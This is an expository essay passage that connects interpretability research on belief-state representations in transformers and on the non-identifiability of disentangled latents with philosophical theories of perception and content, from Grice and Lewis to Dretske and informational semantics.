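Without further assumptions they are not. Suppose that images depend on two independent factors, the strength of the light $z_1$ and the size of an object $z_2$, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

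$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the same normal distribution. A process that starts with $u_1$ and $u_2$, converts them back into light and size, and then applies $g$ produces the same images just as often. A learner therefore can't determine which pair is the real one from any number of images, even though every change in the light alters both $u_1$ and $u_2$.

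Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, infinitely many other sets of factors mix all of the original ones and generate the same data. They note that Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen obtained a similar result in 1999 for recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture. Newman's objection to Russell is similar, since in both cases the evidence fits far too many descriptions of its causes.

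Learning methods might still succeed in practice despite the theorem, because real images are not arbitrary and the methods have built-in preferences. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, each at six settings and from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of images of simple shapes, toys and cars. All the methods were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code (here ten numbers) and rebuild the image from it. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well the ten numbers separated those factors.

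Some models did well, but the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The researchers also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took settings that had worked on one set of images and tried them on another, the resulting models did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. The experiment shows that a model can find the right factors without anyone being able to tell from the data that it has. It does not show that unlabelled learning always fails, because the methods are old and the images are simple.

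Locatello and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra evidence that could help a learner identify hidden causes: images in a time sequence, groups of images known to share a factor, and interaction with what it sees. Someone who can move the lamp, for instance, can soon tell whether the patch is a bump. Joshi and colleagues describe a modified autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some properties. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the properties that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot separate them.

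Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. Joshi and colleagues point out that the ease of labeling an SAE latent does not show that it belongs to the only possible set of latents, or to the set that matches the factors that produced the data.

### Tracking a hidden process

A network that only has to predict may not need the true factors. If two hidden processes generate exactly the same data, a predictor loses nothing by ignoring the difference between them. It needs only to distinguish pasts that make different futures likely. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that several fields arrived at this idea independently, including reinforcement learning and computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics.

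Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, applied it to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They generated data with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

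An observer who knows these numbers but sees only tokens can calculate a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is her current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for moving between states while emitting token $x$, her new belief state is:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. She starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After an A, her probabilities are (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, they become about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The B is evidence for the second state, but the process seldom changes state, so the first remains a serious possibility.

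Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers, to predict the next token. The training data did not include the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe from the transformer's activation vectors to the belief states an ideal observer would have, and the fractal appeared in the probe's output.

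The fractal was not an artefact of fitting the probe. It emerged gradually as the network trained, and a probe fitted on 20% of the data reproduced it on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs collapsed the fractal to a point in the middle of the triangle.

The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the experimenters gave the probe the correct answers. A linear probe would work equally well if the network stored a reversible linear mixture of the three probabilities. So the experiment shows that the network contains the information in a simple form, but not that it has a separate feature for each hidden state.

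Mess3 is also limited because its belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other linearly, so a probe that finds one will find the other. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a group of three has just begun learns nothing about the second bit from the first, but must remember the first to predict the third. Many belief states of this process imply the same next-token probabilities.

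The transformer represented them differently. The researchers compared distances between its representations with distances between the ideal belief states and found an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect score. For distances between next-token probabilities, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. They found this geometry only when they combined the activations from all the layers. They did not test in either experiment whether the network used the information it stored.

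It is also unclear how far the finding extends to realistic data, where a full belief state would need more numbers than an activation vector has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that large models are under strong pressure to split what they learn into parts. For example, ten independent switches have 1,024 joint settings, but an observer can track them with ten probabilities.

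### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the last. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel. Its attention layers move information between positions by adding up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what this restriction should do to the belief states. The best that attention can do is to start from the probabilities before any evidence and add a separate correction for each token:

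$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. One version of Mess3 they used is noisier, keeping its state with probability 0.7 and emitting the matching token with probability 0.6. After A and then B, Bayes' rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17), while adding a separate correction for each token gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). The sum is close, but it leaves out the interaction between the two tokens.

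In one-layer transformers, Piotrowski and colleagues found the geometry of these separate corrections just after attention. The rest of the layer then transformed it into the geometry of the full belief states. Their theory also correctly predicted that attention to earlier tokens would fade at a particular rate. It correctly predicted, too, that a process whose evidence alternates in sign with distance would require two attention heads, the units that add the corrections, because attention weights cannot be negative. These results are better evidence of a belief-like computation than a successful probe alone, although the theory matched the intermediate geometry closely only for a middle range of noise levels.

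### Belief states in large language models

Each of these transformers had seen only the output of one hidden process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed. The language models had to learn each process from the prompt. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ ranging from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

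They also replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one at the last ten positions of a prompt. The model's prediction moved towards what the new belief state implied. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect.

The models' actual predictions were less impressive. For the model the paper examines most closely, they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the network tracks only the previous letter, but a slightly longer window could explain much of what they found. They also leave open whether the information in a belief state beyond the next-token probabilities affects later predictions.

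Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, favour the short window. They compared 12 language models with standard prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched the language models in every case. They then probed one model on a process that requires a long memory to predict well. They could read the correct belief state from the model's earliest layers, but when they replaced the entire activation vector in those layers with one from a different sequence, the prediction did not change accordingly. In another model, the belief state was just as readable, but no replacement changed the prediction accordingly.

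In later layers of the first model, replacing the belief state did change the output. But of the computations Dai and colleagues tested, one based on a weighted combination of the last few tokens had the strongest effect overall. They conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a limited window, even where a longer memory would give better predictions, rather than carrying out optimal step-by-step inference. This is compatible with the interventions by Balcells and colleagues, because a network could compute a rough belief about the hidden state from a few recent letters and then use it.

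### Inference without premises

Some philosophers object that perceptual systems do not infer in the ordinary sense, which is to accept one thing because one accepts another. A detector could output "bump" whenever a patch is brighter at the top. It would give the answer that the Bayesian perceiver considers more likely, but nothing inside it would represent the direction of the light. The detector would work because light usually comes from above, but it would not use that fact as a premise.

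Some trained networks behave as if they were estimating a hidden state but seem to compute only a weighted sum of recent tokens. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model and found that its output was almost exactly a fixed weighted sum of the last eight tokens.

A defender can reply that premises need not be conscious or verbal. On this view, a system infers if it has separate states for the evidence and for what the evidence supports, and if a change in one affects the others as the rules of inference require. Suppose a woman spends some weeks in a room lit from below. Afterwards she sees bumps where she used to see dents, and she also judges differently which surfaces have lighter paint, without having practised this. A single stored assumption about lighting would explain both changes, whereas the simple detector has nothing to connect them.

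In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran a test of this kind on 45 tiny transformers. In their data, a two-valued cause has two effects, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability, say 0.8. Symbols for all three appear in random order. If the first symbol shows that one effect is positive, the cause is positive with probability 0.8, and the other effect is positive with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If both effects are positive, the probability that the cause is positive rises to about 0.94.

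The researchers found a direction in the activations that encoded which way the evidence pointed. When they pushed the activations along it, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect both shifted and kept the relation that Bayes' rule prescribes. That relation probably would not have held if the transformers had learned to make the two predictions separately. The transformers also extended the method to a set of symbols for which they had never had to predict the cause from both effects, though they gave the combined evidence too little weight in those cases.

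The mechanism is odd because the direction records only whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced, and a later rescaling step strengthens the prediction when two effects agree. Mohammadpour and Franke nevertheless call it genuine Bayesian inference for this task. That seems fair if inference depends only on how internal states affect one another. Someone who thinks inference also requires accepting a conclusion for a reason will not be persuaded, and further interventions are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

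Even so, the transformers could not have learned that the cause produces both effects. The same statistics would arise if one effect produced the "cause", which produced the other effect. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their data cannot settle its precise causal role.

Even if the network is inferring, that does not tell us what its inferences are about. In the simplest hidden Markov model that generates a given set of data, each belief state corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for all future tokens. The activations that Shai and colleagues decoded could therefore represent the hidden state of the process, or only which tokens are likely to come. Bayes' rule describes the changes from one activation to the next equally well in both cases.

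## What makes an experience a perception of a particular object

When someone sees a clock, the clock is only one cause of her experience. Her eyes, her optic nerve and the sun also contribute, but she sees none of them. H. P. Grice tried to explain what makes the clock the object she perceives. That question is narrower than the question of what her experience represents the clock as being.

### How Grice did without inner objects

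Grice thought that philosophers had neglected the causal theory because they took it to imply that nobody can observe material objects. He started from a version that H. H. Price had described, in which to perceive an object is to have a sense-datum that the object causes, and perceptual consciousness is fundamentally an inference from effect to cause. If sense-data are inner items, the perceiver is directly aware only of them and has to infer that the clock is there, much as Russell's perceiver has to infer that the sun is.

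Grice separated the claim about causes from the claim that we perceive inner objects, and dropped the inner objects. On his proposal, to say that someone has a sense-datum of a clock is only to say that it looks to her as if there is a clock. This states a fact about her without introducing a mental picture that she looks at in place of the clock, so the claim about causes can be judged separately.

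One objection was that people say "it looks red to me" only when somebody doubts or denies that the thing is red. The remark would be bizarre, and perhaps neither true nor false, if someone said it of a British pillar box in broad daylight. In that case Grice could not use such statements to analyse ordinary seeing, which seldom involves doubt. He replied that a remark can be misleading and still be true. A tutor who reports only that Jones has beautiful handwriting and grammatical English implies that Jones is hopeless at philosophy, but the tutor's words don't mean that. Similarly, saying "it looks red" suggests doubt because people usually make the stronger statement, "it is red", when they can. A patient can say it to her eye doctor without suggesting doubt.

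He gave the same kind of answer to the objection that nobody talks about the causes of normal experiences. If an elephant is coming up the street and a man thinks his eyes are deceiving him, a friend can tell him that it looks as if an elephant is coming because one is. The same remark would be pointless at the circus but still true.

### Which of the causes is the object

Grice's analysis of perceiving comes to this. A person X perceives an object M if and only if:

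1. it looks (or sounds, or feels) some way to X, and
2. M is causally responsible for its doing so, in the right kind of way.

"If and only if" means that nobody perceives an object unless both conditions hold, and that nothing more is needed when they do.

Grice uses two cases to show that the second condition is necessary. In one, it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, in front of her open eyes. But an expert is stimulating her cortex, and her impression stays the same when somebody moves the clock or takes it away. Grice thinks we would deny that she sees the clock, because it plays no part in producing her impression. The other case is the mirror example, with pillars instead of red balls.

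Causing an experience is not enough to make something the object perceived, because the sun and the perceiver's eyes also help cause it. Price suggested that the objects perceived are the causes that affect a person's impressions selectively. Altering the clock would alter only a few of her impressions, whereas altering the sun would alter everything she sees in daylight.

Grice answered with an example in which several objects are seen on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. Tampering with one torch changes how its object looks but not how the others look. Each torch therefore meets Price's test, even if it is hidden and nobody sees it.

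Grice therefore proposed to indicate the right kind of causation by example. When I look at my hand in a good light, my hand is responsible in a certain way for its looking to me as if there is a hand. I perceive an object if it contributes to my experience in that kind of way, "whatever that kind of way may be". He left out light waves and the retina because many people who know what seeing is have never heard of either. He saw nothing absurd in an ordinary concept that leaves a blank for a specialist to fill in. For example, if we wondered whether a creature with strange sense organs could see, we might well want a specialist to compare those organs with the human eye.

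### Deviant causal chains

Philosophers call a causal chain deviant when it begins with the right object and ends with an experience that matches it, but takes a route that does not amount to perceiving. Lewis describes several in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980). In one, a wizard casts a spell that makes the onlooker hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to be of a wizard casting a spell. In another, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that always produce the experience of one particular landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, and by chance he is facing a landscape like that. The scene causes a matching experience, but he does not see.

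Grice can say that neither process is the kind by which a hand makes it look as if there is a hand. But he then needs a way to tell which differences from the usual process matter. Lewis describes a prosthetic eye in which a television camera feeds a computer, which sends signals to electrodes in the brain. This process also differs greatly from the usual one, yet Lewis thinks that people with such eyes would see. He says the same of a hypothetical minority whose natural visual systems work on different principles from everyone else's.

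We could widen the standard process to include the camera and exclude the light meter. Lewis objects that this is backwards, because we would be deciding which processes to include by asking which ones let a person see. The blank space in Grice's concept is therefore a difficulty. A specialist can describe how a hand in view produces an experience and how a prosthetic eye does, but she cannot tell from those descriptions alone which similarities make both cases of seeing.

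### Strawson and Lewis on dependence

P. F. Strawson thought that the everyday idea of perception already included the causal condition. In a 1979 essay, reprinted in *Vision and Mind* (Noë and Thompson 2002), he imagines a man gazing idly through a window. Asked to describe his visual experience, the man mentions deer grazing under elms. When told to leave out any claim about what is really there, he says that it was as if he saw deer and elms. Talking about green and brown patches instead would misdescribe the experience. Strawson concludes that we take ourselves to be immediately aware of objects, rather than starting with neutral data and building a theory of objects on them.

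Strawson saw no conflict between this immediacy and causal dependence. We treat perception as a generally reliable way of finding out about things that exist whether or not we perceive them. He thought this already involves the idea that if the thing had not been there, we would not even have seemed to perceive it.

Lewis's answer to the deviant chains uses dependence of this sort, but over a whole range of possible scenes. Let $e(s)$ be the visual experience that a scene $s$ would cause in a certain person. She sees if the actual scene belongs to a large class of alternatives, divided into many subclasses, such that:

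$$e(s)\ \text{closely matches}\ s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the class}$$

$$e(s) \neq e(t) \quad \text{whenever } s \text{ and } t \text{ are in different subclasses}$$

The blind man with the light meter fails the first condition, because a sunlit car park would also give him the experience of a landscape. The prosthetic eye meets both conditions. The second condition is needed because an experience with almost no content, like one in pitch darkness, matches every scene equally well, so the person can't use it to tell which scene she faces. Russell's principle was that different percepts have different stimuli. Lewis thinks of seeing as a capacity to discriminate, so he needs something closer to the converse, that sufficiently different scenes produce different experiences.

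The conditions concern what would happen rather than what usually happens. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire may produce meaningless splotches most of the time, but its owner sees while the wire touches its contact. The match between experience and scene also doesn't have to hold for every alternative scene. If a laser beam shone into someone's eyes, it would blind her at once, but she can still see a garden now. The size of the class of alternatives, the number of subclasses, and the closeness of the match are all matters of degree, so Lewis expects borderline cases, such as partial blindness and crude prostheses.

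The dependence must also run in the right direction. Suppose a computer monitors a man's brain, predicts his random hallucinations a few seconds ahead, and projects matching scenes onto a screen in front of him. His experience matches whatever is on the screen, but the screen does not affect his experience, since his earlier brain states produce both.

The case Lewis found hardest involves a censor. A woman's eyes work normally, and the scene in front of her causes a matching experience in the normal way. But if the scene were different, the censor would intervene and give her the same experience by other means. As things are, he does nothing. Lewis concluded that she does not see, because she cannot tell this scene from any other.

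Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, thought this plainly wrong. Between the scene and the experience there is an intermediate stage, such as the signal in the optic nerve. If the scene had been different, the signal would have been different. If only the signal had been different, with the same scene and the censor already standing down, the experience would have been different too. So the experience depends on the signal and the signal depends on the scene, even though the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt proposed that this stepwise dependence is enough for seeing. Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* confirms that Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat, so Lewis wrote the objection to his own view as a joke.

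The objection is still a good one, because most people would hesitate to say that a bystander who does nothing can make someone blind. If the woman does see, her seeing depends on the process actually at work in her, and the alternatives matter only as evidence of how each step in that process works.

Lewis also limited his account to seeing in general, setting aside what it is to see a particular thing. An example from Paul Snowdon suggests that dependence alone would not explain this. A man looks at a coin that has an identical coin directly behind it. If the front coin had been missing, everything would have looked the same to him, yet the front coin is the one he sees. To explain why he sees that one, we have to go back to Grice and ask which coin the light came from.

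### Whether the causal condition belongs to the concept of seeing

Hardly anyone denies that objects cause our experiences of them. Grice and Strawson also claimed that this is a conceptual truth, part of what "seeing" means. Snowdon argued against the conceptual claim in a 1981 paper. He points out that most educated people also believe that the earth goes round the sun, but that does not make it part of the concept of the earth. A conceptual truth about seeing should have support that anyone with the concept can readily acknowledge, without experiments or textbooks.

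Snowdon did not think Strawson had supplied an adequate argument for the causal theory. Experiences could reliably match the world because some third thing produced both. And someone who sees a thing might still have seemed to see it if it had been absent. Snowdon imagines a man who has taken a drug that would make him hallucinate a clock, except that the noise of a real clock is keeping the drug from working. The man sees the clock, but without it the drug would have worked and things would have looked the same to him.

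Grice's cases are better support, since anyone can judge that the woman whose cortex the expert stimulates does not see the clock. But that judgement does not establish why she does not see it. One explanation is that the clock did not cause her experience, and there may be others.

Snowdon finds a rival explanation in the work of J. M. Hinton. Grice treats its looking to her as if there is a clock as one kind of state, which occurs both when she sees a clock and when she hallucinates one. What makes the difference is whether a clock caused it. Hinton's idea, as Snowdon revises it, is that there is no such common state. "It looks to her as if there is a clock" is true in either of two situations:

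- something looks to her to be a clock, or
- it is for her merely as if something looked that way.

Philosophers call this view disjunctivism because of the "or", though it is unrelated to Fodor's disjunction problem. Snowdon explains its effect on the causal theory with a comparison to marriage. Suppose someone proposed that Ann is married to Bob if she is a spouse and Bob played a suitable causal role in making her one. This would be absurd, because being a spouse just is being married to someone, and we need only add that this person is Bob. Likewise, in the first of the two situations, something looks to her to be a clock, and she sees whatever that something is. The clock does not have to produce a further, separate state in her. In Grice's example, everything would have happened in the same way without a clock, so the clock cannot have looked any way to her.

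Defenders of the causal theory can reply that a hallucination may be indistinguishable from seeing, and that the simplest explanation is a state common to both. Disjunctivists answer that two states can seem the same without being the same, but this leaves them with little to say about what a hallucination is. Strawson later tried to defend the causal condition without assuming a common state. Snowdon's argument does not require disjunctivism to be true. As long as disjunctivism is a coherent rival, our judgments about the cases are not enough to establish the causal condition.

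Hyman argues in *The Evidence of our Senses* that the conceptual claim makes ordinary beliefs too hard to justify. Anyone who believes that Candy spilt her milk thereby believes that Candy caused it to spill. If causation is part of the concept of seeing in the same way, then in believing that I can see a table, I also believe that a table is causing my experience. Beliefs about causes need evidence unless we can observe the causing, as we can when a boulder flattens a hut. It is much less plausible that I can observe a table causing my visual experience. Hyman therefore thinks that the belief needs evidence, and that the causal theory has no satisfactory account of what that evidence could be.

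Grice and Strawson would say that the evidence is how things look. Grice had noticed a difficulty with this. We know that smoke comes from fires because we can find fires without relying on smoke, but nobody can find tables without relying on experience. One answer he considered is that the comparison is unfair, because people had to discover by observation that fires smoke, but not that red things tend to look red.

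A causal theorist can also reply that the causal condition follows from the concept of seeing only indirectly, as Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms. Someone can accept the axioms without believing the theorem. In the same way, a person could believe that she sees a table without having any belief about causes, and Hyman's argument would fail. But this reply gives up Strawson's claim, which Hyman quotes, that causal dependence is inherent in the concept "in a gross and obvious way".

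### What non-philosophers say about the cases

If the condition were that obvious, people with no training in philosophy should agree with Grice about his examples. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 140 people, mostly students, through the University of Warwick. They excluded seven who had studied philosophy and 65 who got a comprehension question wrong, which left 68. Each participant read six short cases in random order and rated a statement such as "You see the actual snake" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly).

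| Case | Situation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mirror hides the pillar and reflects an identical one | 2.1 |
| Dog | A virtual-reality headset covers the eyes and shows a similar dog | 2.4 |
| Elephant | A drug makes a tomato look like an elephant | 2.6 |
| Clock | A scientist stimulates the brain, and a matching clock is present | 4.4 |
| Snake | A drug makes it look as if there is a snake, and a matching snake is present | 4.7 |
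| Tomato | Normal vision | 9.4 |

Participants mostly agreed with Grice when something physically blocked the view, but their answers were divided when nothing did. For the snake, 22% chose 1 and 21% chose 10, and for the clock, 25% chose 1 and 15% chose 10. The difference between blocked and unblocked cases was statistically significant. Stating outright that things would have looked the same without the object had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that ordinary intuitions strongly support only a weaker condition, that nothing may stand between the perceiver and the object.

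They considered whether participants took "see" in the sense in which a drunk man sees pink rats, and thought that the word "actual" made this unlikely. The wording of the cases seems a more serious problem. The snake case doesn't specify that the participant's eyes have stopped working, so someone could reasonably suppose that she sees the real snake despite the drug. Snowdon had noticed a similar gap in an example about Lady Macbeth, who hallucinates blood on her hands until her nurse smears real blood there. The description doesn't rule out that she then sees the real blood.

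The clock case more clearly rules out a causal role for the object, because the scientist is stimulating the brain "so that" a clock appears. But the case also says that he would make a clock appear even if there were none, so a participant might take him for something like Lewis's censor. The researchers also had to drop just over half their sample, and those who remained were young and mostly students. The results therefore count against Strawson's claim that the condition is obvious to everyone, but they are weaker evidence that people would still reject it if they clearly understood that the object played no causal part.

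### One horse and many properties

Suppose that the hypothetical horse unit has an activation of 8.3 for a photograph of a grey mare called Bess. The unit has no experience of how things look, so only the causal half of Grice's analysis applies, though that half is still useful. The photographer's lamp helped to cause the activation, like the torches in Grice's example, but it was Bess whose shape and colouring the camera recorded in the usual way. If Bess has a twin in the next stable, we would need the photograph's history to tell which of them is in it, because the activation could be the same for both.

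We can't tell from that history what the unit represents Bess as. She is a horse, a mare, an animal and a grey thing with four legs, and the same causal chain leads back to her under each of these descriptions. If the next photograph shows a cow at night and the unit gives a high number again, the cow is the object according to Grice's analysis. That doesn't settle whether the unit has wrongly represented the cow as a horse or rightly represented it as an animal.

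Grice did not intend his analysis to explain what properties an experience represents an object as having. He allowed that a person can see something through rough glass that makes it unrecognisable, and that someone who sees a speck on the horizon may be seeing a battleship. He also explicitly set aside causal theories of what makes an object have a property, such as the view he found in Locke that to be red is to be apt to cause certain experiences.

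Lewis's range of alternative scenes is a little more helpful. A researcher can replace Bess with a pony, a cow or a sofa and record how the activation changes, to learn which differences the unit responds to. But Lewis also needs to know whether an experience matches its scene, which requires knowing the experience's content. He takes that content, roughly, from the beliefs that the experience tends to produce. A unit in an image classifier has no beliefs that could supply its content. The researcher has only a pattern of high activations for some scenes and low activations for others, and informational theorists try to derive the content from that pattern.

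## Information as a measure of what a state is about

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images and records whether the hypothetical horse unit fires, meaning that its activation passes some threshold.

| Image shows | Number of images | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| A horse | 100 | 95 |
| A cow at night | 20 | 15 |
| Something else | 880 | 9 |

The unit fires 119 times, and 95 of those images show horses. Firing therefore raises the probability of a horse from 0.10 to 0.80, so it carries information about horses. It also raises the probability of an odder condition, "horse or cow at night", from 0.12 to 0.92, so it carries information about that condition too. Under an informational theory of content, only probabilities of this kind can determine which of these conditions, or of many others, the firing represents.

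### Dretske's demand for certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory of his 1981 book. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if:

$$P(s\text{ is }F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F \mid k) < 1$$

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading, together with what the receiver already knows ($k$), makes it certain that there is. In an example from Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, a message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office carries the information that he is at the bar, provided you already know that he is in one of the three places.

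The dependence also has to be lawful. A thermometer in my living room carries information about the temperature there, but not about the temperature in my neighbour's living room, even if the two rooms happen to be equally warm. If my room had been colder, the thermometer would have shown a lower reading, but a change next door would not have affected it.

One of Dretske's three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1 was that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a horse and 0.91 probable that it is brown, and so carry both pieces of information. But the probability that it is a brown horse might be only 0.83, which is below the threshold.

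Another reason is his xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy preserves the original. With a threshold of 0.9, both links could pass at 0.91 while the chain as a whole fell below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that A.

His remaining reason is that information should be enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. You still would not know if the number of red balls were raised to 99, so any probability threshold below 1 seems arbitrary.

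On this definition, the horse unit does not carry the information that there is a horse, because 0.80 is less than 1. It also does not carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. In this set of images, the unit's firing guarantees only that the image is one of the various images that make it fire.

### The case against certainty

Few real signals meet Dretske's standard, a problem Scarantino calls the Stringency Problem. A stock example of information in Dretske's sense is a Geiger counter whose click guarantees that an atom has emitted an alpha particle. In *Probability and information*, Suppes objects that no counter in a complicated experiment is 100% efficient, and that physicists expect some false alarms and misses. It would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information.

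Dretske answered that although a voltmeter's spring might weaken, or a prankster might interfere with the wires, people who take a reading treat these things as fixed. He called this fixed background the channel conditions and argued that possible changes in it do not count when we work out the probabilities. He admitted that deciding what to treat as fixed is partly a practical matter.

This works for far-fetched sources of error but not for ordinary ones. In Scarantino's doorbell example, we may ignore the possibility of a demon who presses the button, but children who ring and run away are common enough that a ring does not make a visitor certain. For the horse unit, we might treat daylight as a channel condition, which would exclude the cows at night. If all the horse photographs were taken by day, the probability of a horse given firing would rise to 95/104, or 0.91, still below 1 because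 of the nine other images.

Suppes was not troubled by the arguments about combinations and copying. He replied that a conclusion resting on several uncertain premises should be less certain than each of them, and that information does decay when it is passed on many times. Both replies seem right. The ball-in-the-bag argument is better, but it is about knowledge. A theory of what a state is about doesn't need a link to knowledge, since people have thoughts about horses without knowing that any are present.

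The other main objection is that a signal cannot carry false information. Dretske intended this, and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But if the content of a state were just the information it carries, no state could misrepresent anything. He therefore held that the content of a belief depends on the information-carrying role that an inner structure acquires during learning, so his account relies on function as well as information.

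Even certainty would not single out one content. As Dretske points out, whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. A perfect horse unit would carry the information that there is a horse, that there is an animal, and that there is either a horse or a cow at night.

### Theories that compare probabilities

Without the demand for certainty, a signal can support a hypothesis by making it probable or only by making it more probable than it was, a distinction Scarantino takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When the horse unit fires, the probability of a cow at night rises from 0.02 to 0.13, a sixfold increase that still leaves a cow very unlikely. For a signal to carry information about a hypothesis, Scarantino requires only that it change the hypothesis's probability, up or down.

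On this definition, every state carries information about many things. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, describe a group of theories in which a state represents whichever of these things it is most closely tied to statistically. They note that neuroscientists often reason similarly when they take a neuron in early vision to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly.

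Marius Usher proposed such a theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). As Artiga and Sebastián set it out, an inner state $R_i$ represents a kind of thing $S_i$ if it meets two conditions:

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad \text{for every other kind of thing } S_j$$

$$P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j) \quad \text{for every other inner state } R_j$$

The upper line compares things in the world by how reliably each produces the state. Horses make the horse unit fire with probability 0.95, and cows at night with probability 0.75. The lower line compares states. Imagine an "animal" unit that fires on all 100 horses, but also on all 20 cows at night and 180 other animals. When it fires, the probability that a horse is present is only 100/300, or 0.33. For the horse unit that probability is 0.80, so of these two units, the horse unit represents horses.

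Usher's theory also prefers "horse" to "horse or cow at night", because the probability of firing given the disjunction is an average of the probabilities for its two parts:

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{horse or cow at night}) = \frac{100 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.75}{120} = 0.92$$

A disjunction's score is an average of its members' scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them. This seems a welcome result, but the same arithmetic favours ever narrower contents. If 40 of the horses are grey and the unit fires on all of them, "grey horse" scores 1.00, which is higher than the score for "horse". Artiga and Sebastián also object that the theory leaves no room for states that really have disjunctive contents, or for two states with the same content. If a network has two horse units, only the one with the higher probability in the lower comparison can represent horses.

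In *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, Rupert (1999) compares only things in the world, and allows only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, as candidates for what a term refers to. He also counts only the encounters that the individual has actually had. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's inner term occurs in four of her six encounters with one kind, all three with a second, and one of four with a third. On Rupert's theory, the term refers to the second kind because it produced the term every time, even though the first kind produced it more often.

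The restriction to natural kinds excludes both "horse or cow at night" and "grey horse". It suits concepts of animals and minerals, and Rupert meant it only for those. Interpretability researchers also report features for bridges, programming errors and legal phrases, which his theory does not cover.

### Average information and the information in one event

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that the content of a set of neural responses depends on the causes with which they have the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". He considers the whole pattern of responses because neurons respond to inputs in varying degrees, and so are not really detectors. His example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly. Across all the conditions experimenters have tried, its firing depends most on horizontal motion in the visual field, so it represents that motion.

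He measures dependence by mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty and a fair die about 2.6. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} P(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s,r)}{P(s)\,P(r)}$$

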